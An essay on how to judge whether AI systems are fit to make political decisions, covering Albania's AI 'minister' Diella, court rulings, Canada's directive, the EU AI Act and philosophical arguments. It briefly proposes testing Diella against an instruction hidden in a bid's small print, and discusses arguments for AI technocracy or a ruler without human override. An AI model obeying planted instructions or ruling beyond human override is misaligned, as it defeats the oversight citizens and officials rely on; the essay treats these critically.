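# Judging whether an AI system is fit to make political decisions: tests of capability and standards of legitimacy

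## What does it mean to judge a machine fit for political decisions?

Tax offices already use software to pick out suspicious returns, and employment services use it to decide where to send help. Some people would go further and let an artificial intelligence (AI) system make choices that politicians make now. In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman describes a chatbot named Alisa that challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018. In 2025, Albania's government gave the title of minister to a system called Diella.

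Judging whether an AI system is fit to make political decisions means asking whether it decides well (capability) and whether it may rightly decide for other people at all (legitimacy). A decision-maker can easily have one without the other. A retired finance minister may understand budgets far better than the current minister and still have no right to set the budget.

### Political and administrative decisions

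When ministers set the level of housing benefit, a payment that helps poorer tenants with their rent, they decide how much rent the state will cover, for whom, and at whose expense. This is a political decision, a binding choice for a community about ends, priorities or the distribution of benefits and burdens. Clerks then make an administrative decision, applying the settled rule to work out what a claimant with a particular rent and income should receive. Two careful clerks with the same file should reach the same sum, but two careful ministers may well set different levels without either making a mistake.

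Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, makes much the same distinction between generating rules and applying them. Computer scientists similarly separate mechanism (how a system does something) from policy (what it should do). Bryan Ford applied this distinction to government in a 2020 conference address, *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy*. He would allow AI a cautious role in low-level mechanisms but no role in defining policy.

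The line between applying a rule and making one is not always clear, though. Suppose that a benefit depends on who lives in the household, and a claimant's grown-up son sleeps at home three nights a week. A caseworker would once have judged whether he counted. When the agency automates, a developer settles the point for every claimant at once, which looks more like making a rule. A system can therefore involve political decisions even if nobody bought it to make them. In *Automated Decision-Making and the Problem of Democratic Legitimacy in the Relocation of Discretion*, Eva Erman, a political scientist at Stockholm University, argues that democratic legitimacy can survive this shift if the discretion stays inside a publicly accountable body, as with Sweden's KROM system, but suffers if it passes to private vendors, as with Michigan's MiDAS.

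### Four roles

A machine could take part in setting the benefit level in four roles, each with more power than the last.

As a *tool*, an AI system supplies a figure that humans have asked for, such as how many tenants would fall into arrears at each of five possible levels, and ministers then choose. The evidence needed is fairly modest, because analysts can compare past estimates with what happened. But even a tool can shift power. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) gives the example of COMPAS, a program whose risk scores American judges consult before deciding whether to detain a defendant until trial. Its maker, Northpointe, gained an influence over detention that had previously belonged to the state.

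An *adviser* recommends a level. Forecasts alone never yield a recommendation, so an assessor has to examine how the system weighs one aim against another. The assessor also has to find out what people do with the advice. In Poland an AI system recommends how to allocate resources to raise employment, and clerks are supposed to review its recommendations. They question fewer than 1% of them, according to *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*. The recommendations may be very good, or the clerks may be busy. Either way, the adviser comes close to deciding, and a test of the advice alone would not reveal it.

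A *decision-maker within a mandate* sets the benefit level itself, within limits that humans have authorised, and humans can override it. Nobody approves each decision before it takes effect, so testers need to know how the system behaves across its whole mandate, including in conditions unlike those in its training data. They also need evidence that the override would work, which means that someone must be able to notice a bad decision in time and must still know how to set a benefit level without the machine.

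The last role is the *ruler without override*. Lechterman imagines something close to it, an "algocrat" that follows its own judgements about justice and the common good and counts citizens' preferences only where it finds them relevant. People could not correct its mistakes, as they can in the other roles, so the tests would have to catch every serious mistake beforehand, including mistakes about circumstances that have not yet arisen. The tests would also have to assess the system's goals, since nobody else would be choosing them. It is hard to say what evidence would be enough.

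### Capability, legitimacy and belief

*Capability* is how well a system performs the tasks that a decision involves. People can easily underestimate how many tasks there are. Lechterman points out that elected officials negotiate compromises, manage staff, sit on committees and meet the people a policy affects. He grants that an advanced AI agent might conceivably do all this. A chatbot that answers questions about its political programme has shown only a small part of this capability.

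*Legitimacy* is the right to make binding decisions for others, whatever people think of it. Stone and Mittelstadt treat it as a relation between those who wield power through an automated system and those subject to that power. They direct the demand for justification at the officials who use the system and the specialists and firms who design it. They also separate legitimacy from fairness, which concerns how someone uses power once they have it. A benefit system could be fair even if its operator had no right to run it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes a similar point about public agencies, arguing that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient because the state's authority also rests on legality, reasons, participation and review.

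*Perceived legitimacy* is people's belief that a decision or decision-maker is rightful, and researchers measure it with surveys and experiments. The belief can be wrong, as when the public thought well of Enron until its misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect such errors to be especially common with automated systems, because people stop questioning what they use every day, software looks objective, and owners often keep its workings secret. They object to using public belief as the test of legitimacy, but they don't want to discard it altogether, since a system that people refuse to deal with cannot do its job, and public pressure can force its operators to improve it.

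Political scientists also divide legitimacy by its source. Input legitimacy comes from people's participation, chiefly through elections. Throughput legitimacy comes from the quality of the procedure, such as its openness and accountability. Output legitimacy comes from results. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* describes these as government by the people, with the people and for the people, respectively.

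These terms can mislead because writers use them differently. Schmidt uses all three as normative criteria, standards that a government ought to meet. Engel treats the same division as a description of what people believe, so he tests it in a laboratory. He and his colleagues had participants earn money at a tedious task and pay 30% of it in tax to one of ten organisations. Participants could pay to replace a random choice of recipient with one that they could influence, and they were willing to pay more for more influence. Most also believed, correctly, that the other participants would pick recipients they themselves approved of, and the researchers concluded that people sought a say mainly to get the result they wanted. Students choosing charities may not behave like voters choosing a government, but the experiment suggests that people who want a say in a decision may want it for the result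 rather than for its own sake.

Output legitimacy also connects the question of whether a machine is capable to the question of whether it has a right to rule. If good results alone can confer that right, a machine could earn it by doing the job well, but otherwise no test score will be enough.

### The case for asking at all

One reason to take the idea seriously is that people often make political decisions badly. *Political Machines* (2019), an article in *Moral Philosophy and Politics*, bases its case on errors in human judgement. In one of its examples, a study of 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania found that the best schools tended to be small, and the Gates Foundation put $1.7 billion into creating small schools. But the worst schools also tended to be small, because results from small groups of pupils vary more. The article also draws on the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who tested political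 experts on their forecasts. He found that those with more expertise were more confident but no more accurate, and he could find no field in which experts clearly beat even crude extrapolation.

The article concludes from this that officials have a duty to make the best decisions they reasonably can, which includes using the best available method. If engineers produced an ethically sound system that provably decided better, officials would have a moral obligation to consult it. The argument draws on the philosopher Jason Brennan, who defends epistocracy, or rule by those more likely to decide correctly. The conclusion is milder than the premises might suggest. The system would advise officials, who would have to take its suggestions seriously but would not have to step aside.

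The article's evidence is strongest on prediction. If a formula forecasts arrears better than an expert does, that is a good reason to use it, but its accuracy has no bearing on how much hardship a society should tolerate to keep taxes down. Even on prediction, the article is a little hasty. It cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein for the finding that people do worse than algorithms where the available cues are weak. But Kahneman and Klein also count long-term political forecasts among the cases that nobody can predict, and there an algorithm has no useful cues either. And a person could have caught the small-schools mistake just by looking at the bottom of the table.

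Henrik Skaug Sætra goes further. In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020), he considers a state in which AI replaces human decision-makers over much of policy. A technocracy is rule by technical experts, and his argument for an artificial one has three premises:

1. A society should evaluate policies by its own fundamental moral values, and finding those values is the first purpose of politics.
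2. It should implement whichever policies come out best.
3. In certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic questions, AI is better than humans at finding and enacting those policies.

The provisional conclusion is that AI should have the power to discover and enact policy. To test the argument, Sætra imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin that takes goals and constraints and returns decisions. Rigorous tests have shown that it far outperforms human experts, and no one has found a major error, but no one can work out how it reasons. Sætra asks whether the society should use it.

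He raises five objections and thinks none is fatal. The first is that people need politics in order to flourish. He answers that few take much part now, and that a politics confined to basic values might be easier to join. He gives a similar answer to the second, that people will not consider a government legitimate if they have no part in it. The third is that computers should not make decisions affecting human wellbeing, which he says would rule out brake assistance in cars. The fourth is that the machine would be opaque. He replies that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, and that citizens could judge the machine by its results. The fifth concerns accountability, for which he suggests a human council to supervise the machine, or legal responsibility for its producers.

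The answer on legitimacy is the weakest. Sætra begins from the claim that a dictator's decisions would lack legitimacy however good they were, but then states the objection as one about what people will *deem* legitimate. Even if people did deem a machine's decisions legitimate, those decisions could still lack legitimacy.

He acknowledges that the third premise is an assumption. He did not believe that the AI of 2020 could support a full technocracy, and he accepts that the paper is "null and void" if the capability never arrives. He also stops assuming magic when he turns to systems that people build. Their makers have interests, often commercial ones, and models trained on normal behaviour broke down during the Covid-19 pandemic. He therefore requires supervision, a working backup and human control over society's basic goals, so his technocrat would make decisions within a mandate, though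 a very wide one.

How much the machine may decide depends on where goals end and means begin. Ford would presumably count the level of housing benefit as policy and keep it with humans. Sætra could count it as a means to some agreed value, such as protecting poor tenants without discouraging work, and let the machine set it. But that value does not determine the level until someone decides how much hardship to accept to encourage work, and that choice is what makes the decision political. The box has the same gap. Sætra stipulates that it passed its tests, but it is hard to say what such tests could measure.

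### Compared with what?

*Political Machines* and Sætra both compare the machine with people as they are. *Political Machines* requires only that the machine make better decisions than small groups of humans would, not perfect ones. Sætra claims only that an AI technocracy might improve on "what we currently have". The word "adequate" means nothing without some such comparison, and at least three are possible.

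Whether a system is judged fit can depend on the standard used. Suppose that officials miscalculate 8 housing claims in every 100, and a new system miscalculates 5. Officials who check one another's work miscalculate 3, and the legal limit is 2. The system is more accurate than current officials, but it is less accurate than the best available human procedure and fails the absolute threshold. A report of only the first comparison would be true, but it would omit most of what a minister would want to know.

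Comparing a machine with the people now in office makes it easier for the machine to qualify the worse they govern. The comparison can also excuse too much. Sætra answers the complaint about opacity partly by noting that existing government is opaque too. The philosopher John Danaher, whose objection Sætra reports, replies that an existing fault is no reason to accept a more serious form of it. The best human procedure is a fairer comparison, but someone has to test it first, which costs money.

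An absolute threshold often makes more sense for legitimacy. German constitutional law, as Engel describes it, requires a statute for any interference with freedom or property, and officials must owe their appointment to a government that parliament put in place. An AI system does not meet the second requirement by outperforming those officials. Private bodies may sometimes exercise delegated powers, and superior expertise can help justify the exception, but someone has to make the case explicitly.

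The threshold may also depend on the kind of decision. In an interview, IFFS's *Are public decisions made by artificial intelligence democratically okay?*, Erman finds it very hard to see how AI could legislate in a democratically legitimate way. She describes a sliding scale from legislation through policy-making to administration, and her working hypothesis is that different points on it need different criteria. Erman (2025) discusses the two ends of the scale in *Automated Public Decision-Making and Democratic Legitimacy*. Rule-based software might suffice for routine, low-stakes work such as processing standard applications, provided that it is transparent and someone answers for it. But she argues that officials cannot fully delegate decisions to machine learning without losing democratic legitimacy when those decisions involve value judgements or have large effects on society. Decisions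 in the middle of the scale are harder because they can combine routine calculation with judgement. For example, raising housing benefit each year in line with rents requires both arithmetic and a choice about which rents to count.

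## What have governments and courts required so far?

Awarding a public contract falls somewhere in the middle of Erman's scale. Officials apply set criteria to the bids, but someone first has to decide how to weigh quality against price, or whether local firms deserve an advantage. In September 2025 Albania's government said it would give this work to Diella, and a year later the country's Constitutional Court had to determine what kind of entity the government had appointed. Most other law on automated decisions covers decisions about individuals, such as visa applicants or convicted defendants.

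### Diella's appointment

AKSHI, Albania's National Agency for the Information Society, built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and launched it in January 2025 as a chatbot to help people use the government's online services. In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed it to his cabinet. CP24's *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025) quotes him describing Diella as a member who "is not present physically but has been created virtually". Press reports of the announcement said that Diella would gradually take over decisions on all public tenders, in which firms bid for government contracts. Rama promised that tenders would become "100% incorruptible", according to Vox News' *DW: What happens to responsibility when power has no human face?* (2025).

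The legal texts were more limited. On 12 September President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama as prime minister by a decree that also made Rama responsible for setting up and running a virtual minister called Diella. A second decree three days later, which appointed the rest of the cabinet, repeated the provision. As 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026) describes them, the decrees gave Diella no powers.

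Parliament approved the new government on 18 September, after watching a recorded speech by Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional Albanian dress. The speech described Diella as "not here to replace people, but to help them", according to Channels TV's *'I'm Not Here To Replace People,' Albania's AI Minister Speaks To Parliament*. But it also promised decisions free of favouritism, nepotism and corruption, El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports. The government had not made clear whether Diella would assist officials or make decisions as a minister.

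The Albanian government seems to have published almost no evidence that Diella could do the work it was given. Prime Minister Edi Rama had not explained how far humans would oversee the system or how the government would stop people from manipulating it, according to ProPakistani's *Albania Appoints First-Ever AI "Minister" to Fight Corruption* (2025). Imeri's *Albania's Diella* (2025) notes that he also gave few details of the language model behind it. Diella had spent eight months as a chatbot helping people find forms on a website, but that has little in common with choosing a construction firm to build a road.

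A relevant test would not have been very hard to design. The government could have given Diella the files of 200 old tenders, including 20 that investigators later found to be rigged. Testers could have counted how many of the 20 it caught and how many honest tenders it wrongly flagged. Experienced procurement officers could have judged the same files for comparison. Testers could also have tried to trick it, for instance by hiding an instruction to the language model in the small print of a bid, since dishonest bidders would have good reason to do the same.

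### Diella's first year

Nearly a year after the appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) concluded that Diella's role in public tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, the head of Albania's Public Procurement Agency, told BIRN that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications, El País reports. Until then, nobody could have checked Diella against a specification of what it should do.

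By then prosecutors were investigating AKSHI. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and cash. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the agency's director, her deputy and two company owners, but had not yet indicted anyone.

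Nothing so far suggests that anyone misused Diella, and the contract to develop it was not among the suspect tenders. The investigation still matters to whether Diella is fit for the job, because the people who maintain a procurement system can change its criteria, decide which records it receives and write the reports on how well it works. If the allegations are true, Albania chose the wrong agency to build a system meant to prevent corruption. *Algorithmic Rule* (Vinge and Fjaestad, 2025) similarly argues that most earlier scandals involving AI in public administration were due to the institutions that managed the technology rather than the technology itself.

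In November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement and announced a second AI system, Gjoni, which would join Diella and focus on particular procurement processes. He also changed the original promise. The process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen", he said in remarks published by Albeu, and any losing bidder who had doubts could check every page by hand. In the same speech he said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, published by the government's Media and Information Agency, states that technology will support each step but people will still make the decisions. The plan is for Diella to gather information on each business from more than 40 public registers and to oversee technical specifications, cost estimates and the evaluation of bids.

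Formally, this moves Diella from decision-maker to something between a tool and an adviser. The change is an improvement if officials actually examine what the system proposes. But Vinge and Fjaestad warn that an individual employee often finds it difficult, and sometimes impossible, to reject a decision a machine has proposed, and the Polish clerks rarely questioned one. Checking by hand also helps, although a losing bidder can only do it afterwards, and a small firm may lack the time or money to go through a long file.

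Rama's speech included figures that could serve as baselines for measuring Diella's effect later. Contracts negotiated directly, without prior notice, fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts attracted a single bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. But these figures measure competition rather than honesty. Three firms can agree in advance which of them will win and then all submit bids, so both figures could improve while corruption stayed the same.

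### The Constitutional Court's decision

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the provisions on Diella in the two decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure, had given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or statute, and had breached the rules for appointing ministers. The court dismissed their claim by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

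The judges did not decide whether a machine may be a minister. The Albanian constitution lists the kinds of case the court can hear, and the judges considered three of them, according to an announcement reprinted in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuse rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026). First, the court can review general rules. It found that the provisions on Diella were not general rules, because they concerned one named office-holder, the prime minister, and did not by themselves create any new powers or bodies. Second, it can settle disputes between branches of government about who holds a power. It held that the MPs could not start such a dispute, because the president had not interfered with any of their powers. Third, it can check whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office. It found that Diella did not hold one, regardless of the word used in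 the decrees.

The decrees therefore remain in force, but the court has not found them constitutional. ATV, a Bosnian broadcaster, reported this more clearly than most other outlets.

The third answer is somewhat circular. The MPs complained that Diella did not meet the requirements for a minister. The judges replied that those requirements did not apply, because Diella is a computer program without legal capacity and does not represent "a real physical person" (judgment quoted in Albanian in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale*, 2026). So the defect the MPs pointed to put the appointment beyond the court's review. This is legally defensible, since a court that reviews office-holders needs an office-holder to review. But it also lets a government call a system a minister and avoid the usual checks on ministers, at least through this kind of challenge,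 as long as it gives the system no legal power.

The court explained that Diella is only a tool, with no legal personality, no rights of its own and no capacity to act independently. It isn't a ministry either, because a ministry has an organisational structure, its own assets and legal responsibility for what it does. The judges described Diella as an instrument for processing data on public tenders faster and more efficiently.

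They then went beyond the case and set out conditions for any public body that uses AI. The use of a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. Radio Nacional (2026) gives the fullest account of what follows from that principle:

- A public body needs a clear and predictable legal basis for using AI, especially where the results may affect people's rights, duties or interests.
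- It must ensure human and institutional oversight, cybersecurity and the protection of personal data, and it must prevent discrimination and algorithmic bias.
- It must be able to suspend the system if there is a risk that someone has manipulated or compromised the data.
- The body or official to whom the law gives the power remains responsible for whatever they do through the system, and cannot use the technology as an excuse.

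The first condition, a lawful basis, matters in practice. Australia's automated Robodebt scheme pursued welfare recipients for debts without one. The last condition fills a gap in Albania's original plan for Diella, because the government had never named a person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, according to El País.

The conditions are much more specific about responsibility than about performance. In the published accounts, they include no minimum accuracy and no test that a system must pass, and they do not say who should check. They also do not settle whether an official may remain legally responsible for awarding contracts while letting Diella choose every winner and looking at the results once a month. Diella would then hold the power in practice. The court's demand for human oversight may rule this out, depending on how much oversight is enough.

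Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented because they thought the court should have decided the case on its merits and struck the provisions down. In their view, a minister must be a natural person who takes political and legal responsibility for decisions, so an AI system cannot do the job. On this view, Diella would not qualify even if it judged every tender correctly. They also argued that calling Diella a minister was more than a political choice or a matter of image, because the title conflicted with the laws that organise the cabinet and the state administration.

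Another judge agreed with the result but thought the court needed to decide only that the provisions were not general rules. The majority also examined two kinds of claim that the MPs had never made, and the judge worried that its answers might prevent someone else from bringing those claims properly in future.

### Other machines in office

In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI would join its board of directors as a voting member. A vote is more formal power than Albania's Diella has ever had, but SKAI's single vote changes the outcome only when the human directors are closely divided. Most of the board's decisions are commercial, but the fund owns much of the country's energy and transport industry, so some decisions are at least partly political, such as whether to keep an unprofitable railway line open.

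The United Arab Emirates chose a weaker role for AI. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and government companies. Ministers would still make the decisions, but outsiders cannot tell from the system's title how often ministers disagree with it.

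AI candidates for election have attracted publicity but had little success. Developers in New Zealand created a chatbot called SAM in 2017 and hoped it would stand in the 2020 election. In 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood for the British parliament as "AI Steve", and Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to leave the decisions to a chatbot named VIC. OpenAI cut off Miller's access to the model, saying he had broken its rules on political campaigning. Neither man won. If either had, he would have held the office himself, and the law would have treated the machine as an adviser, even if he had promised always to obey it.

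In an election, voters decide before a machine gets any power, whereas Albania, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates did not ask their publics directly. Winning would give a candidate like Miller a strong claim to legitimacy, but it would be weaker evidence of the chatbot's capability.

### What general laws require

No country seems to have a general test that a machine must pass before it can hold political office. Several countries regulate more ordinary automated decisions, and those rules are the closest thing to an existing standard.

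Canada has one of the most detailed sets of rules. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in 2019 and has revised it several times since. It applies when a federal department uses an automated system to make an administrative decision about a client, or to help an official make one. Before launch, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a long questionnaire about the system, its data, the kind of decision and the people it affects. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, and the department's duties increase with the level.

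| Level | Expected effect of the decision | Expert review before launch | Who may make the final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | None | The system | No special approval |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | At least one reviewer | The system | No special approval |
| III | High; lasting and hard to reverse | At least one reviewer | A human | The department's most senior official |
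| IV | Very high; permanent | At least two reviewers | A human | The Treasury Board |

Departments also have to test for unintended bias before launch, check that their data are accurate and up to date, and monitor the results afterwards. They must publish the completed assessment. People whose applications fail are entitled to an explanation. At levels III and IV, the department also needs a backup plan in case the system stops working.

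The directive requires real evidence and makes clear who has to approve a risky system. Its main weakness is that the department fills in the questionnaire about its own system. The tool also deducts 15% from the score if the department adopts enough safeguards. A system that scores 55% starts at level III, where a human has to make the final decision, but the deduction drops it to level II, where the system can decide alone. Rewarding safeguards is reasonable, but this deduction lets a department avoid the most important one, the human decision, by adopting others.

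The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, works from a list of uses instead of a score. A system counts as "high-risk" if, for example, public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or judges use it to help them research the facts and apply the law. Its provider, usually the company that developed it, has to do the following before putting it on the market:

1. identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them;
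2. check that the training and test data are relevant and sufficiently representative;
3. write technical documentation and make sure that the system keeps logs;
4. reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state in the instructions what that level is;
5. design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override its output and stop it.

The person overseeing the system must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. This is a sensible response to the problem Vinge and Fjaestad describe, but awareness may not help an official who has too many files to review each one carefully.

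Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system usually certifies its own compliance. Outside bodies check some biometric systems and many regulated products, such as medical devices, but not usually systems that decide on benefits. A public authority that uses a high-risk system must assess its effects on fundamental rights and send the results to a regulator. The regulator can investigate, but the authority does not need its approval before using the system. The Act sets no numerical minimum for accuracy. Some laws elsewhere require an independent audit instead of self-certification.

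None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but that July the National Law Review reported that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the list and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, already applies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where the person explicitly consents, or where a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still demand that a human step in and can contest the decision.

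Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and it is hard to say whether that includes a decision in which a clerk approves every recommendation within seconds. The EU's Court of Justice addressed a related question in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a public body could not avoid Article 22 just by putting an official's name on an automated decision.

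Article 22 of the GDPR does not require proof that a machine decides well. An organisation planning to use one for serious decisions must normally assess the risks to people's data and rights, but it does this itself and must consult the regulator only if a high risk remains. The exception for decisions authorised by law also lets national parliaments set their own limits. Germany allows fully automated administrative decisions only if a legal provision permits them and they involve no discretion, which comes very close to letting machines apply rules but not make them.

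American courts have mostly had no statute of this kind to apply. The best-known case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from the risk-assessment program COMPAS, which rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison.

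Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He said that he could not challenge the accuracy of the scores because Northpointe kept its method secret, that his sentence was not individual because COMPAS relied on data about groups, and that COMPAS took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information that went into the scores, which came from his own answers and public records, and that the judge would have passed the same sentence without the scores.

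But the court limited how judges can use COMPAS. They may consider the scores, but may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also carry a written warning to the judge that, among other things, the method is secret, the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, some studies suggest that COMPAS may treat minority defendants unfairly, and nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.

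The last item concerns whether the scores predict reoffending in Wisconsin, which a test of capability would examine first. The court responded to the lack of evidence by requiring a warning about it. Nobody had to approve COMPAS before judges began to use it. Each judge has to decide how much weight it deserves, usually without any training in statistics. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and had received few answers.

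### Decisions outside these rules

These rules mainly protect individuals from administrative or judicial decisions. If a Canadian department used a system to decide whether one tenant qualified for a benefit, it would have to complete the assessment. If the finance minister used a similar system to decide how much every tenant should receive, the directive would probably not apply, because the minister would not be making an administrative decision about a client. The EU's list of high-risk uses is similarly limited. It covers systems that grant or refuse benefits to particular people, but does not mention systems that recommend how generous the benefits should be.

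Most of these rules would not apply to Diella either, even if Albania were already in the EU. Public procurement is not on the list of high-risk uses, and Article 22 protects only people, while most bidders for large contracts are companies. A system that chose who would build a motorway could therefore face fewer duties under these rules than one that decided a claim for housing benefit, although losing bidders could still challenge an award under procurement law.

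This is partly because lawmakers were responding to systems that agencies already used. The law has also never required this kind of evidence from politicians. A new housing minister may need to be a citizen of a certain age and to have the support of parliament, but does not have to pass an exam on housing. If the minister does badly, parliament or the voters can remove them. A government that wanted a machine to make a minister's decisions would therefore find no pass mark in existing law. It would have to set its own, which would require a way to tell a good political decision from a bad one.

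## Can political decisions be scored as right or wrong?

Scoring a decision as right or wrong requires a correct answer to compare it with. When an agency tests software that calculates housing benefit, it can take 500 old claims, work out the correct payment for each from the rules, and count how often the software's answers match. Testing a system that sets the level of the benefit is much harder, because no rule gives the correct level. Comparing the system's choice with the minister's would measure only how well it imitates the minister, which is little help if the government wanted the system because ministers choose badly.

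To score political decisions as right or wrong, testers would need a procedure-independent standard, a measure of a good decision that does not depend on how it was reached. Criminal trials have one because there is a fact about who committed the crime, so a jury can follow every rule and still be wrong to convict an innocent person. A lottery has no such standard, because the winner is whoever holds the ticket picked in a properly run draw. Political decisions can be scored only to the extent that they resemble verdicts rather than lottery draws.

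### Innerarity's argument

The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity doubts that algorithms can take over politics. In *Governance of Algorithms* (2025), he separates political from technical issues, much as Ford separates policy from mechanism. He argues that people can resolve political issues only through value judgements, and that algorithms are good at pursuing aims but contribute little to choosing them.

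Innerarity's example is the system that assigns pupils to schools in New York City. It could give as many families as possible the school they want, or it could aim for a balanced social mix in each school. There are good reasons for both, and a city that wants some of each must decide how much. Suppose new software raises the share of families who get their first choice from 70% to 80%, but rich and poor children end up in separate schools more often. Whether this is an improvement depends on which aim matters more. Innerarity concludes that nobody can claim to produce better decisions with machines without first having a criterion for a good decision, and politics has no uncontested one.

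He also argues that political situations are often too unclear for algorithms. In *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024), a report for UNESCO, he accepts that AI helps where there is a lot of data and the options fall into two categories, but finds it limited where data are scarce or the situation is ambiguous. Greblo (2025) makes a stronger claim in *Intelligenza politica e intelligenza artificiale*. He argues that algorithms suit stable, well-defined conditions such as a game of chess, whereas people in a democracy disagree even about what the problem is. For example, some think homelessness is a shortage of houses, and others think it is a shortage of mental health care. Greblo believes that no technical progress will remove this limit, because it comes from the nature of the technology.

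The point about values is persuasive, but it applies to people as much as to machines. If no data can settle how much family choice to give up for a better social mix, the mayor can't find the answer in data either. Nobody can score the choice as right or wrong, but a machine could still pick a balance, as a mayor does. Innerarity would object to the machine's legitimacy rather than its capability, because he thinks legitimacy comes from citizens' power to decide, however well or badly they use it.

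The point about ambiguity does concern capability, but it is less convincing. Greblo says he has in mind systems designed for a specific task, and his comparison with chess suits them. Large language models, however, answer vague questions even when many of the facts are missing. The answers may be bad, but testers can find that out only by checking them, not by deducing it from the definition of an algorithm. People also struggle with uncertainty. Tretter, in *Opportunities and challenges of AI-systems in political decision-making contexts*, notes that leaders have to decide even when they can hardly predict the consequences, and he counts AI among the tools that could help them.

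In the UOC interview *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, Innerarity says that machines lack the common sense to understand a context and fill in missing information. He mentions a Dutch algorithm that treated mistakes by migrants who knew little Dutch as benefit fraud, and says a human would have immediately understood what had happened. The case illustrates his point well, but an assessor could also have scored the algorithm's mistake, because whether those people had tried to cheat is a question of fact.

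Innerarity also treats political decisions as open to some assessment. He writes that democracy tends to produce better decisions than the alternatives, and in the UOC interview he describes it as an invention that makes people less likely to keep repeating the same mistakes. Calling one decision better than another, or calling something a mistake, requires at least a rough standard.

### Outcomes that almost everyone rejects

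Famine, unlawful detention and defeat in war are bad by any reasonable standard, so a government that causes a famine has done something worse than make a choice that some people dislike.

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) defends the idea that some political decisions are better than others. He needs only a minimal notion of moral truth, on which, if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust. He also asks why, if fairness were all that mattered in a procedure, a country should not replace its elections with a coin flip, which is much cheaper and gives everyone an equal chance of affecting the result, namely none. Almost nobody would accept this, and Estlund suggests the reason is that people expect voters to choose better than a coin would. That expectation makes sense only if something other than being chosen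 by voters can make a decision better.

The coin-flip argument is inconclusive, since people may prefer a vote simply because it responds to what they want, whether or not they want the right thing. The argument from disasters is stronger. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund lists war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide as outcomes to avoid, and few people would dispute any of them.

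Even if everyone agrees that famine is bad, testers still need a way to score the decisions that came before it. Suppose one government stores enough grain for all but the worst harvest in a century, and that harvest comes. Its neighbour stores nothing and has good weather. A test based on results would give the careless neighbour the higher score. It would be fairer to judge both governments on what they knew at the time, but then testers have to decide how much risk was acceptable. Money spent on a larger reserve can't be spent on clinics, so people who all dread famine can still disagree about how much grain to store.

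Wars raise a similar problem, since some citizens think it is right to fight and lose rather than surrender. Unlawful detention is probably the easiest of the three to score, because a court can rule on whether the government had the legal power to hold each person.

### The parts of a political decision

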